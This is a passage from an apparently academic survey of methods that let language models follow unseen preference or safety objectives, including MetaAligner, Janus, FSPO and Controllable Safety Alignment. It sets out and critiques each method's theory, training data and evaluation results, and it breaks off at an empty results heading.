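Baxter's result concerns the number of training tasks more than which tasks to choose. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin studied the choice of tasks in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning: The Importance of Task Diversity* (2020). They too assume that the training tasks and the new task depend on the same features, and that the learner fits a simple final layer to examples of the new task. Their bound on the new task's excess error is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of examples of the new task grows. The second shrinks as the amount of training data grows, but it is divided by a diversity score ν. For linear tasks, ν depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of w·wᵀ over the training tasks, which measures how well those tasks cover the direction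 they cover least.

In the toy example, that eigenvalue is zero for "accurate" and "brief", no matter how many mixtures of the two the developer adds, and the bound is useless when ν is zero. Adding "kind" raises the eigenvalue to 1/3. Replacing "kind" with "brief, with a touch of friendliness" lowers it to about 0.002, some 180 times smaller, which reflects the same problem as the amplified noise.

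In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul, Chen and Ganguli found a threshold for how many distinct problems a model must train on to handle new ones. They trained transformers on linear regression problems, with example inputs and outputs in the prompt. Below the threshold, the network treated a new problem as if it had to be one of the old ones. Above it, the network did about as well on new problems as ridge regression, the best method for problems drawn from the full distribution. The number itself shouldn't be applied to language, where objectives aren't random vectors, but a reward model trained on only four principles could similarly treat each new principle as the nearest of those four.

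In all three results, the learner has labelled examples of the new task. A zero-shot guarantee needs the further assumption that descriptions relate to objectives in a regular way that the learner can infer from the training sample. This and the other assumptions tend to fail for the objectives of most interest.

An objective contrary to training, such as "prefer the answer with more mistakes", has almost no probability under D if the developer only writes down desirable qualities. Even if it made up one draw in a thousand, always getting it wrong would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the model's average error, so a guarantee about averages barely constrains how the model handles it. The regularity assumption may fail too. A poor encoder might place this objective next to "prefer the answer with fewer mistakes", at (0.9, 0, 0.1). Even with all three columns of M in place, the toy model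 would then score y1 at 0.82 and y2 at 0.63 and choose the more accurate answer. No linear map can correct this while treating "accurate" and "kind" properly, so the encoder has to change. The theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues can handle this objective, however, because a negative weight on accuracy lies in a direction the training covered, and a few labelled examples could be enough to find it.

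The assumption of shared features can also fail for a new objective. It fails for the request to use words that a six-year-old knows, because φ has no entry for vocabulary and no choice of M can add one. The main reason to hope that a pretrained language model would do better is that it has far more than three features, though researchers disagree about how much pretraining contributes.

### Coverage in real data

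The scaling results are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. The score of the largest Text-to-LoRA hypernetwork rose from 66.0 with 64 training tasks to 67.7 with 479, but Charakorn and colleagues lengthened the training in proportion, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. The smallest version did slightly worse with 479 tasks than with 256, probably because it lacked capacity. Sun and colleagues report that HyperSteer's score on unseen prompts rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training prompts, so each doubling adds about the same improvement. Neither experiment varied the diversity of the training tasks or prompts while holding their number fixed. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to this, reporting that a hypernetwork beat its baselines in a larger share of domains as task diversity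 grew.

A benchmark for personalisation shows more directly that many descriptions can give little coverage. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) needed a large population of simulated users who disagree about which of eight good answers is best. A common method is to write a persona for each user and ask a model what that person would prefer. When they tried this with 500 personas, a majority chose the same answer for about 90% of prompts. They then built users without any text, making each user's reward a randomly weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which has the same w·φ form as the toy example. With these users, a single answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts.

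The 500 descriptions therefore produced much less variety than random mixtures of ten scorers. This may be partly because the persona texts went to an ordinary reward model, which would have produced similar labels for any set of personas if it had never learned to use such text. Whatever the cause, a developer who generates training data this way gains little coverage from 500 descriptions if the labels barely change from one to the next.

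Too much disagreement can also be a problem. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FSPO* that meta-learning needs both diversity and shared structure. When they generated preferences for synthetic users, they measured how often each pair of users disagreed and regenerated the data if disagreement was too high. This applies the shared-features assumption to building datasets, since a model trained on objectives with nothing in common would have nothing to transfer.

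### Learning from a few examples

Two recent methods apply meta-learning to preferences, treating each user as an objective. Both are few-shot, and they show what meta-training adds when there is little information about the new objective.

Cai and colleagues use MAML in their method, Meta Reward Modeling, which gives each user a reward w·φ(x, y). The base functions φ are learned and shared across users, while the weights w are specific to each user. The inner loop takes one gradient step on w from a common starting point w0. The outer loop improves w0 and φ together, with extra emphasis on the users who are hardest to fit.

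In the toy example, the initial weights w0 = (0.5, 0.5, 0) score y1 at 0.70 and y2 at 0.55. If a user who likes warmth picks y2, one gradient step of size 1 on this comparison changes the weights to about (0.34, 0.50, 0.43). The model now scores y2 higher, at 0.84 to 0.60, without using a description. The step also reduces the weight on accuracy, although the user never objected to accuracy, because the friendlier answer happened to contain more errors. Another comparison, in which the friendlier answer is also more accurate, would begin to correct this mistake.

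Cai and colleagues tested the method on real people's choices. Their data covered 1,287 users with about six conversations each from PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with language models, and 40 users with many more labels from a set of Reddit summaries. They held half the users out of meta-training and used those users' examples only for adaptation. Accuracy on these unseen users, averaged over 20 random splits, was as follows.

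| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 training pairs per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model for everybody | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Best earlier personalised method | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, first-generation embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, second-generation embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The last row gives the headline figures, but the third row is a fairer comparison because most of the baselines also used the first-generation embeddings. In that row, the method beats the best earlier one by 0.4 points on both datasets. Meta-learning seems to contribute to the method's accuracy. When Cai and colleagues instead trained each user's weights separately on the few examples available, accuracy on PRISM's unseen users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, which is worse than using a single model for everybody.

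Even the full method was right only 37.9% of the time for the worst-served tenth of PRISM's unseen users. Some of that is bound to be chance, because each person contributed only about three conversations to the test, and selecting the lowest scores makes accuracy look worse than it is. Using two base functions instead of one helped slightly, but adding more did not, so the data contain either few directions of disagreement or too few labels to reveal them.

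FSPO (few-shot preference optimisation) puts several of a user's past choices in the prompt, followed by a new question, and trains the model with a preference loss similar to DPO's to favour the answer that this user would pick. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user from those choices, then uses it to answer. Singh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and their largest test covered 1,500 synthetic users whose preferences a language model labelled from written personas. The win rates below are against the same Llama model without personalisation, on held-out users and questions.

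| Method | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Examples in the prompt, no meta-training | 63.2% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a self-written description | 90.3% |
| No examples or meta-training, true persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

The meta-trained model scored 19 points higher than a model given examples without meta-training. Scores rose with the number of examples, from 65.7% with one to 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. Some of the improvement over the base model may have little to do with the individual user, since a baseline that apparently used the preference data without personal examples reached 72.4%. In a study with 50 real people, who each answered 11 questions, FSPO's answers won 68% of comparisons with the base model's.

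The last number in the table is the most relevant to zero-shot work. A model with no special training, given the right description, did as well as a meta-trained model that had to infer a description from eight choices. However, the comparison favours descriptions, because the judge picked the winners using the same persona text that the model had in its prompt, and no such text settles every question about a real user.

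### What examples supply that a description may not

Singh and colleagues' first drafts of those personas show how incomplete a description can be. The drafts listed a few traits and often gave the labelling model no basis for a choice, for instance between vegan recipes and a steakhouse when the persona didn't mention food. The researchers then had GPT-4o go through the pairs of answers. Wherever the persona didn't settle a pair, GPT-4o chose at random and added a sentence to the persona that would justify the same choice in future. This step reduced the entropy of the labels from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin flip, to 0.13.

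Alignment objectives have similar gaps. "Be brief" doesn't specify whether to cut a safety warning or how much accuracy a shorter answer is worth. A labelled pair in which the user keeps the longer, safer answer shows what they prefer in one such case, and a handful of pairs can be enough to estimate the trade-off for ordinary use. A method that learned from choices would also avoid misreadings of the text, such as the encoder's confusion of "more mistakes" with "fewer mistakes".

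Examples can be ambiguous. The user who picked the friendlier answer may have wanted warmth or may have disliked detail. The pair of answers doesn't show which, but the word "warm" would. Examples also carry information unrelated to the preference. Zollo and colleagues found that showing Llama 3 8B an answer the user had rejected, mislabelled as preferred, still improved its responses compared with showing no examples, presumably because a stronger model had written the answer. An improvement from few-shot examples can therefore come from better general quality rather than a closer match to the user's preference.

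The form of the examples matters too. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares two ways of imitating authors the models had never seen. A hypernetwork that saw only compressed representations of the sample texts scored 8.5 points higher on style than a zero-shot baseline, but a judge preferred its output 1.9 points less often. A model with the full samples in its prompt matched the style more closely, but the judge preferred its output only 39.0% of the time. This model could copy surface phrasing that appeared in the samples but would not have appeared in a description.

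## MetaAligner and the correction of answers to fit a stated objective

At NeurIPS 2024, Yang and colleagues presented MetaAligner as the first attempt at multi-objective alignment that extends to unseen objectives. A second language model, the corrector, receives the question, the policy model's answer and a list of objective descriptions, and writes a new answer. The policy model itself is not changed.

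Separate correctors predate MetaAligner. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes Self-Corrector, by Welleck and colleagues, which learned to improve a generator's imperfect first attempt. They tested it on writing programs for maths problems, producing text under word constraints, and reducing toxicity. The same corrector also worked on a larger generator, about as well as one trained for that generator, but a new objective required training a new corrector.

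*Aligner* brought the approach to alignment in 2024. Its small corrector learns the difference between dispreferred and preferred answers, and it works with models available only through an API. MetaAligner splits Aligner's single overall judgement of preference into named objectives and describes them in the prompt.

### One preference pair, two editing exercises

Yang and colleagues illustrate their data algorithm with a conversation from HH-RLHF. The user has asked about cool countries to visit in Asia and now wants to know which one the assistant likes. Answer 1 picks Kolkata, or maybe Xi'an "because it's just a cool place to visit". Answer 2 picks Thailand and Japan for their culture and history. Three reward models score both answers:

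| | Helpful | Harmless | Humour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer 1 (Kolkata) | 0.12 | 2.15 | 0.43 |
| Answer 2 (Thailand and Japan) | 0.37 | 2.17 | 0.29 |

The algorithm groups the objectives by which answer wins. Answer 1 wins on humour, answer 2 wins on helpfulness and harmlessness, and there are no ties. Each group then produces one training example.

For the two objectives that answer 2 wins, the algorithm shuffles the descriptions and inserts them into a prompt that asks for an edit to improve the answer "considering these aspects". The prompt includes answer 1 as the draft, and answer 2 is the target. For humour, answer 2 is the draft and answer 1 is the target. If the answers had tied on an objective, the algorithm would have made another example, with a prompt that asks for an edit equal to the draft on that objective.

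This format requires only a label for which answer is better, so it can combine human ratings, GPT-4's judgments and reward-model scores, but it discards the size of the difference. The gap on harmlessness is 0.02, which is a 50.5% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, yet the corrector trains on it as if it were a clear win. The humour label is also noisy, since the Kolkata answer isn't especially funny.

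A less obvious weakness is that the target can be predicted from the draft alone. In this pair, the Kolkata draft always goes with the Thailand answer and vice versa, so a corrector could memorise both examples and ignore the descriptions. The descriptions become useful only across many pairs, because the changes that make an answer funnier tend to differ from those that make it more helpful. UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the test of unseen objectives, makes the descriptions more informative because it ranks several answers to each query, so the same draft can have different targets under different objectives.

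### The loss and the three training steps

Let x be the query, y0 the draft, y the target and O the shuffled descriptions. The template T combines them into a prompt, with t set to "better" or "equal". Yang and colleagues model the whole system as a product of the corrector δ, with parameters θ, and the policy model π:

π*(y | x) = δ_θ(y | T(x, y0, O, t)) · π(y0 | x)

Strictly speaking, this is the probability of one particular draft followed by one particular correction, and the full probability of y would be a sum over all possible drafts. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into two terms. The second, −log π(y0 | x), depends only on the policy model, which stays fixed, so it drops out. What remains is

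minimise over θ the average of −log δ_θ(y | T(x, y0, O, t))

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on editing prompts. The loss no longer includes the policy model, and the losing answers in the dataset serve as drafts, so training needs neither the policy model's weights nor its answers. At test time the corrector needs only the text of an answer, which any API supplies. Yang and colleagues could therefore correct answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights are not public.

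The drawback is that the corrector is trained on one set of drafts but then has to edit answers from models that were not part of its training. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to Aligner, arguing that relying on a reference response is risky for inputs outside the training distribution. The paper's own method also trains a small module to complement a large model, but it models the answer's probability directly, without an intermediate draft.

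MetaAligner's training has three steps:

1. **Warming up.** The corrector trains on a sample of tied pairs in which the target is identical to the draft, so it learns to copy. *Aligner* also began with an identity stage of this kind.
2. **Equal-preference alignment.** The prompt asks for an edit that is equal on the listed objectives, and the target is the other answer in a tied pair. Most earlier methods ignored ties, but Yang and colleagues think they carry information about what each objective depends on. UltraFeedback supplied about 82,000 of these examples.
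3. **Contrastive-preference alignment.** The corrector learns to turn the losing answer into the winning one, using about 253,000 examples from UltraFeedback.

Yang and colleagues trained correctors with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters separately on each of three datasets. The UltraFeedback correctors were therefore trained on only four objectives: instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Shuffling can arrange the four descriptions into 64 different lists, which is good practice for new combinations, but four objectives are a tiny sample for meta-training. With 1,000 candidate models, Hoeffding's margin for four objectives is over 100 percentage points, so the bound provides no guarantee.

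### Results on the trained objectives

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers with the dataset's reference answers before and after correction, and reported the change in win rate. Ties didn't count as wins, so a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the reference answers won more often.

Correction produced large gains on the objectives used in training. On UltraFeedback, the 13B corrector raised Claude 3 Sonnet's win rates by 30 to 40 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 24 to 40. The average gain on honesty across ten policy models was 11 points with the 1.1B corrector, 34 with the 7B and 44 with the 13B. Gains usually shrank as the policy models in a family got larger. But on a mental-health dataset, the 7B corrector added only 4 points overall to the answers of MentaLLaMA-33B, a specialist model, and made them worse on three of nine tasks.

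Yang and colleagues also compared correction with three methods that retrain the policy model, which was LLaMA2-Chat-7B. The 13B corrector averaged 81.7% on HH-RLHF and 61.8% on UltraFeedback, while the best of the other methods reached 72.7% and 34.1%. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the corrector was nearly twice the size of the model whose answers it rewrote.

The abstract's saving of up to 93.63% in GPU hours comes from comparing the 1.1B corrector, which took 120 hours, with multi-objective RLHF. On UltraFeedback the 1.1B corrector averaged 28.3%, below all three retraining methods. The 13B corrector took 403 hours, about as long as the multi-objective version of DPO. Developers can reuse a corrector for the next policy model, but every answer then requires a second round of generation.

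The choice of judge is also a concern, because GPT-4 both supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback and decided the win rates. The corrector was therefore trained to imitate answers that GPT-4 had rated highly. Lee and colleagues found that the choice of scorer can matter a lot when they rescored answers with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did far worse than it had under the original scorers. They suspect that it had fitted those particular reward models and not the objectives behind them.

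Self-refinement, in which the policy model rewrites its own answer, avoids the need to train a separate corrector. Yang and colleagues tested it by giving LLaMA2-Chat-70B the same editing prompts that MetaAligner uses. The much smaller 7B MetaAligner, trained on several hundred thousand examples, beat it on six of the seven trained objectives in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The paper prints an average of 55.05% for self-refinement on UltraFeedback, but the four entries average 57.8%, so the individual entries are safer to rely on. The discrepancy does not change the finding that MetaAligner did better on most of these objectives.

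### Six objectives outside the training data

For the zero-shot test, Yang and colleagues had LLaMA2-Chat-70B answer 2,700 UltraFeedback queries. The correctors first edited the answers using a prompt that listed the four objectives used in training. The researchers then added six unseen objectives to the prompt one at a time, and GPT-4 judged the results on each objective.

| Unseen objective | What the description asks for | Reported change with the 7B corrector |
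| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | Facts and details, no vague arguments | +25.17 points |
| Factual | Correct statements, no hallucinations | +14.5 points |
| Readable | Easy to understand, not too technical for laymen | +17.5 points |
| Fair | Different points of view, no one-sided arguments | Improved |
| Repeat | No repetition of one point | No figure in the text |
| Length | Concise, no redundant content | Poor result |

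With all ten objectives in the prompt, the 7B corrector's answers beat the originals by an average of 14.25 points on the six unseen objectives. If the gains in the table use the same baseline, the last three objectives improved by only about nine points on average.

The average win rate on the six unseen objectives was 48.5% for the 7B corrector and 61.25% for the 13B, while the 1.1B corrector gained little on most of them. The 13B corrector also did better on "length", where the smaller ones did badly. Win rates were still generally higher on trained objectives. Adding "fair" to the prompt improved fairness but hurt "readable" and "factual", which Yang and colleagues attribute to conflicts between objectives.

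### Did the descriptions cause the gains?

The gains are too large to be noise, since the standard error of a win rate over 2,700 queries is about one percentage point. But the corrector could have improved the answers on "readable" or "specific" without using those descriptions, by writing answers that were better overall.

Adding the objectives one at a time provides a partial control, because the corrector was already editing for the trained objectives before the description of readability entered the prompt, and the paper's chart tracks readability through those steps too. Yang and colleagues report that an objective's win rate surges when its description is added and then stays fairly stable. This pattern is better evidence than the size of the total gain. However, they say only that the figures of 25.17, 14.5 and 17.5 are relative to the objective "unaligned", which could mean the original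 answers or the corrected answers just before the new description was added. They also did not test a dummy description, which would have shown whether a longer list by itself leads to heavier editing.

The side effects of "fair" also suggest that the descriptions mattered. A general improvement in quality should improve results on every objective, or at least not worsen any, but this description improved one and worsened two. Adding opposing viewpoints would plausibly make an answer harder to read. The 13B corrector's result on "length" may be similar evidence, since making answers fuller tends to make them less concise. However, if UltraFeedback's winning answers were shorter than LLaMA2-Chat-70B's, a corrector that had only learned to imitate the winning answers would shorten LLaMA2-Chat-70B's whatever the description said.

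The scaling result is less convincing. Yang and colleagues argue that larger backbones interpret new descriptions more accurately because they are better at in-context learning. On the unseen objectives, the 13B corrector's average win rate was 12.75 points above the 7B's. On UltraFeedback's trained objectives, averaged over ten policy models, its advantage was 12.58 points. If the larger model were especially good at interpreting new descriptions, the gap should have been wider on the unseen objectives. The similar gaps fit a simpler explanation, that the 13B model writes better answers whatever the objective. The 1.1B corrector provides little evidence about scaling because its backbone, TinyLlama, comes from a different model family.

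Similarity to the trained objectives explains only some of the results. "Factual" is close to "truthful", and "specific" overlaps with both "truthful" and "helpful", which asks for useful resources and suggestions. Yet "factual" gained less than "readable", which is not close to any of the four trained objectives. The six new objectives also overlap with each other. A repetitive answer contains redundant content, so it does badly on both "repeat" and "length". The test therefore covers perhaps four or five distinct new standards, and Yang and colleagues list the small number as a limitation.

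It is also unclear whether the 7B and 13B correctors started from a model that had already had alignment training. The paper's main text gives their base model as LLaMA2, but its table of training details lists LLaMA2-Chat, which had already been trained for objectives including helpfulness and safety.

The most serious gap is the lack of a prompting baseline for untrained objectives. Yang and colleagues report self-refinement only for trained objectives, where the corrector had been trained on exactly what GPT-4 would judge. It had no such training for "readable" or "fair", and LLaMA2-Chat-70B might have done as well or better if asked to revise its own answer with the same description. A second baseline would give the editing prompt to the corrector's backbone before any MetaAligner training. Only a comparison of the backbone with the finished corrector could show how much of the performance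 on the six untrained objectives came from training on the other four, and how much from pretraining.

Evidence from newer models suggests that the strength of a prompting baseline could depend on how specific its guidance is. *RefineBench* (2025) tested revision on 1,000 problems from 11 domains, scoring answers with checklists. Most models did not benefit significantly from five rounds of self-refinement, and reasoning models tended to keep fixing aspects they had already addressed. When the prompt included feedback on what was missing, most models improved a lot. An objective description falls between these two conditions because it specifies which quality to improve but not where the answer falls short.

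### What counts as a correction

MetaAligner's training examples resemble replacements more than edits. In the travel example, the target keeps nothing of the draft. The loss has no term that rewards preserving the draft's content. This matters little for a holiday tip, but a corrector that makes the leaf answer more readable could drop the correct explanation of the red pigments, and a judge that scored only readability would count this as a success.

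Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem when they compared how people and language models edit arguments to make them more appropriate. The models tended to make scattered changes that noticeably altered the meaning, while people made self-contained edits that preserved it. The researchers therefore reward each edit for similarity of meaning, fluency and a human-like pattern, and the whole argument for appropriateness. The system suggests changes sentence by sentence, and the writer can accept or reject each one. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were nearly as appropriate as full rewrites. However, the method does not offer an open-ended prompt, because its reward covers one objective that the researchers chose in advance.

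*Stream Aligner* (2025) also makes Aligner's corrections more local, by applying them one sentence at a time. The policy model writes a sentence, the corrector copies it if it is good and rewrites it if not, and the policy model continues from the result. An early correction can therefore improve everything that follows, and the system depends less on the corrector's ability. Like the importance-sampling method, it changes how the correction happens but not how the user specifies the objective.

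Win rates on an answer's requested objective also don't measure changes to its other qualities. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) asks models to rewrite a text along several dimensions at once, such as making it longer and more formal, with words like "slightly" or "much" to specify the amount. It checks for miscalibration (changes of the wrong size) and side effects (changes to qualities the request didn't mention). One version of its prompt explicitly forbids changes that weren't requested. A MetaAligner test with these measures would ask for readability and check how much accuracy and length changed.

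### Later comparisons and the missing replication

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, compared their method, HoE, with 15 others, including MetaAligner. They call MetaAligner's performance on a dialogue task "comparatively weak". They mainly used reward-model scores instead of GPT-4's verdicts, and they looked at how well each method covers the possible trade-offs between known objectives. This puts MetaAligner at a disadvantage because its prompt has no weights for the objectives. The comparison also doesn't test MetaAligner on new descriptions.

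Li and colleagues contradict themselves about whether MetaAligner needs retraining for new objectives. In their comparison table, they list it as able to add objectives without retraining, but in their discussion they write that a new objective makes its old checkpoints obsolete and requires complete retraining. The table matches MetaAligner's design, in which the user only has to add a sentence describing the new objective. HoE can also take on a new objective without retraining its existing parts, but it needs a model already fine-tuned for that objective.

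They do make the fair objection that some objectives are hard to describe in writing. One of their test objectives is the score from a reward model called "deberta". The model's standard exists only in its weights, so no sentence in a prompt could fully specify it. HoE can work with such a score because it doesn't need a description.

Other recent methods make the same tradeoff. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), each objective has a reward model that scores the answer token by token and steers a frozen language model during generation. The user can change the weights freely, but a new objective requires a new reward model. The method also modifies the language model's token probabilities, so it is harder to use with a closed API than a corrector that needs only finished text.

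Nobody appears to have repeated the six-objective test on current models. The test used answers from a 2023 model and correctors of the same generation. Xu and colleagues tested their MEAL method only by varying the weightings of known objectives, so their work is not a replication. The closest recent experiment is MAESTRO's transfer test, which examines a policy model's own answers rather than a corrector's edits.

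## Models trained on many written preferences and safety rules

Other researchers train the policy model itself on thousands of descriptions, so that it can follow a new one directly, without an added corrector like MetaAligner. The theory of task diversity suggests that this should help, provided the descriptions differ in content and not only in wording. The description usually goes in the system message (or system prompt), text that a developer places before the user's request to set the model's behaviour.

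### Janus and its 197,000 system messages

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, describe a model called Janus. (They are a different team from MAESTRO's.) In early experiments, they found that commercial models could adapt to an unusual system message but open models could not. They suspected that open models had seen too many copies of the same generic line, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so they built a dataset in which almost every example has its own message:

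1. They took 1.27 million instructions from public datasets and cut them down to about 66,000, removing those that already assigned the model a role.
2. They wrote a hierarchy of values by hand, with four dimensions (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness), 18 subdimensions and 107 values. Under style, for instance, the subdimension "conciseness" includes both "concise" and "verbose".
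3. GPT-4-Turbo used these as examples to write three new sets of preferences for each instruction, with each set covering all four dimensions.
4. GPT-4-Turbo turned each set into a system message and wrote an answer that was meant to follow it.

In one example, the user wants a Python function that compares the lengths of two strings. Under the system message, the model should give code straight away, assume basic programming knowledge, show several ways of solving the problem, and consider the ethics of coding. The finished dataset has 197,000 such messages, each with its own answer. Supervised fine-tuning on this dataset turned the pretrained Mistral 7B into Janus 7B.

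The paper counts 797,904 unique values in the dataset, or about four per message, so nearly every value has its own wording. There must be far fewer distinct standards, since "straight-to-the-point code examples" and "quick and straightforward" describe much the same standard.

To build the test set, Lee and colleagues took 315 instructions from five existing benchmarks and had GPT-4-Turbo write three new system messages for each. Removing 24 bad cases left 921. They checked that the preferences were unseen by measuring how much the wording of the test messages overlapped with that of the training messages. The average overlap was 0.17 on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Low overlap rules out copied text but not paraphrases, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote both the training and test messages using the same four dimensions. The test therefore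 mostly covers new combinations and new objectives of a familiar kind. None of the dimensions leaves much room for requests that conflict with answering well, such as a request for mistakes.

In the abstract and results section, human evaluators are reported to have judged that Janus won or tied in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4. The introduction gives win rates of 74.8%, 70.8% and 57.9%, with GPT-4-Turbo as the third opponent. The higher figures count ties in which both answers were good as successes for Janus, so a model could score above 50% against an equal.

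GPT-4-Turbo also scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric covering the four preferences in the message. Janus averaged 4.17, ahead of Mistral 7B Instruct at 3.93 and GPT-4 at 4.10. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was not trained on many written preferences, also averaged 4.10. GPT-4-Turbo had written the test messages, the rubrics and the answers Janus was trained to imitate, which gave Janus an advantage.

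Human annotators also found that 23.7% of the teacher model's reference answers for the test suited the instruction but not the system message. Lee and colleagues removed only 24 cases, so most of these answers stayed in the benchmark. The same model wrote the training answers through a similar process, so many of them probably have the same fault.

### How much of the Janus score measures following

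Lee and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the data removed. In this table, "varied" answers are those GPT-4-Turbo wrote to suit the different system messages. MT-Bench measures general quality.

| System message in training | Answers in training | Score on the 921 cases (1 to 5) | MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ordinary helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Generic | Ordinary helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
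| None | Varied | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied | Varied | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The full method gains 0.29 over ordinary helpful answers. Training on the varied answers without any descriptions accounts for 0.13 of this gain, and adding the descriptions accounts for the other 0.16. This split is approximate. A model trained without system messages can still read one at test time, so some of the 0.13 may come from following it. The descriptions also raised the MT-Bench score, which does not measure these preferences, so some of the 0.16 is probably better general quality.

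In a second, more worrying experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the system messages at test time and graded the answers as before. Janus's score fell only slightly, which they present as evidence of robustness. But the rubrics measure whether an answer meets the preferences in the message, and a model that never saw the message could not have been following it. Most of the 4.17 must therefore come from something else, and only the small drop can be credited to reading the message.

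One likely explanation is that the preferences are easy to guess. GPT-4-Turbo fitted them to each instruction, so a good answer to the Python question would contain code and suit a beginner even if nobody asked for this. Janus had also learned to write long, many-sided answers like GPT-4-Turbo's, which tend to satisfy several preferences at once. By this measure, removing the system message hurt Mistral 7B Instruct much more than Janus, even though Janus was the model trained to follow such messages.

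Janus changes its answers with the message. The average ROUGE-L overlap between its answers to one instruction under three different messages was 0.23, against 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. However, the models sampled their answers at random, so two answers under the same message would also differ, and a different answer may not follow its message any better. Grading each answer against the rubric for one of the other two messages would be more informative, because a model that follows its message should score clearly lower on the wrong rubric.

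Tripling the number of messages from 66,000, or one per instruction, raised the model's average only from 4.14 to 4.17. The paper's scaling table shows larger changes, but its last row conflicts with the main results and seems to have its columns shifted. All three messages for an instruction come from the same generator and the same four dimensions, so the small gain may reflect the data's limited variety more than the value of scale.

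Lee and colleagues raised the score slightly further, from 4.14 to 4.24, by applying DPO to preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer suits the system message, and the rejected answer was written for a different system message with the same instruction. Both answers are competent, so general quality is a poor guide to which one is preferred. *SyRuP* (2026) uses these pairs to train a reward component that steers a model as it generates text. The paper tests this component on the Janus benchmark, so any gain is again on preferences from the same source as the training data.

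### Safety rules as descriptions

Safety rules make it harder to succeed by writing a generally good answer, because the same answer can be right in one deployment and wrong in another. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) train a model to follow a safety config, a statement in the system prompt of which risky content the model may and may not produce. One config, for a game developer, allows fights, blood and dead bodies but bans severed limbs, and allows hostility between nations but bans hatred based on religion or race. Another, for a children's publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions, allows characters to go for a drink only if the drink is coffee or juice.

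Allowing violence also goes against the safety training that most models have had, so these configs include objectives contrary to training.

The training method, CoSAlign, begins with a list of risks. Zhang and colleagues grouped training prompts by meaning, had a language model summarise the largest groups, and edited the result into eight categories, such as violence, privacy violations and "other harms". Each training config names the allowed categories and defines them. Eight categories have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, so ten sentence templates give 2,560 possible configs. However, the researchers held out three categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) for testing. If no training config allowed any of these, only 2⁵ = 32 subsets and 320 configs were left.

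Each training prompt appears with four configs, chosen so that some allow the risks in the prompt and others don't. GPT-4o and a version of it without safety training then write several answers, and a judge lists the risks in each answer and checks whether it addresses the question. The answer collects penalties:

error = 0.1 × (allowed risks) + 3 × (disallowed risks) + 1 if it does not address the question

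The preferred answer in a pair must contain no disallowed risk and have a lower error than the other. In an example from the paper, the user asks how to steal someone's identity, under a config that allows financial crime but not privacy violations. A full answer contains one allowed and one disallowed risk, so its error is 3.1. A refusal has an error of 1 and is preferred. If the config allowed both risks, the full answer's error would be 0.2 and it would be preferred instead. No fixed ranking of the two answers fits both configs, so the model has to use the config's text. Allowed risks still carry a small penalty, so an equally useful answer without them would have an even lower error.

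This process produced 122,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues used them first for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then for DPO.

### CoSA-Score

The evaluation must penalise a model both for breaking the config and for refusing what the config allows. Each answer gets a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal, and a safety score f, which is 1 if the answer obeys the config and −1 otherwise. CoSA-Score combines the products h·f over all prompts.

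Suppose a config allows violence and bans hate speech, and the test has two prompts for each.

| Behaviour | Two violence prompts | Two hate-speech prompts | CoSA-Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything fully | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0 |
| Answers what is allowed, refuses the rest | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| As above, but offers a partly useful safe alternative | 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7 |

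A model scores zero if it refuses every prompt or if it answers every prompt regardless of the config. A model that answers only the prompts the config allows scores just 0.5, because it earns nothing for the half it refuses. The score therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which makes scores from different test sets hard to compare.

These figures are averages over the prompts. The formula in the paper sums over each config's prompts and divides only by the number of configs, which would give 2 instead of 0.5 in the third row. With the 400 prompts per config in the main test, scores under that formula could reach 400. The reported scores are all below 1, so they must be averages, and the formula in later work averages over the prompts.

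### Results on seen and unseen configs

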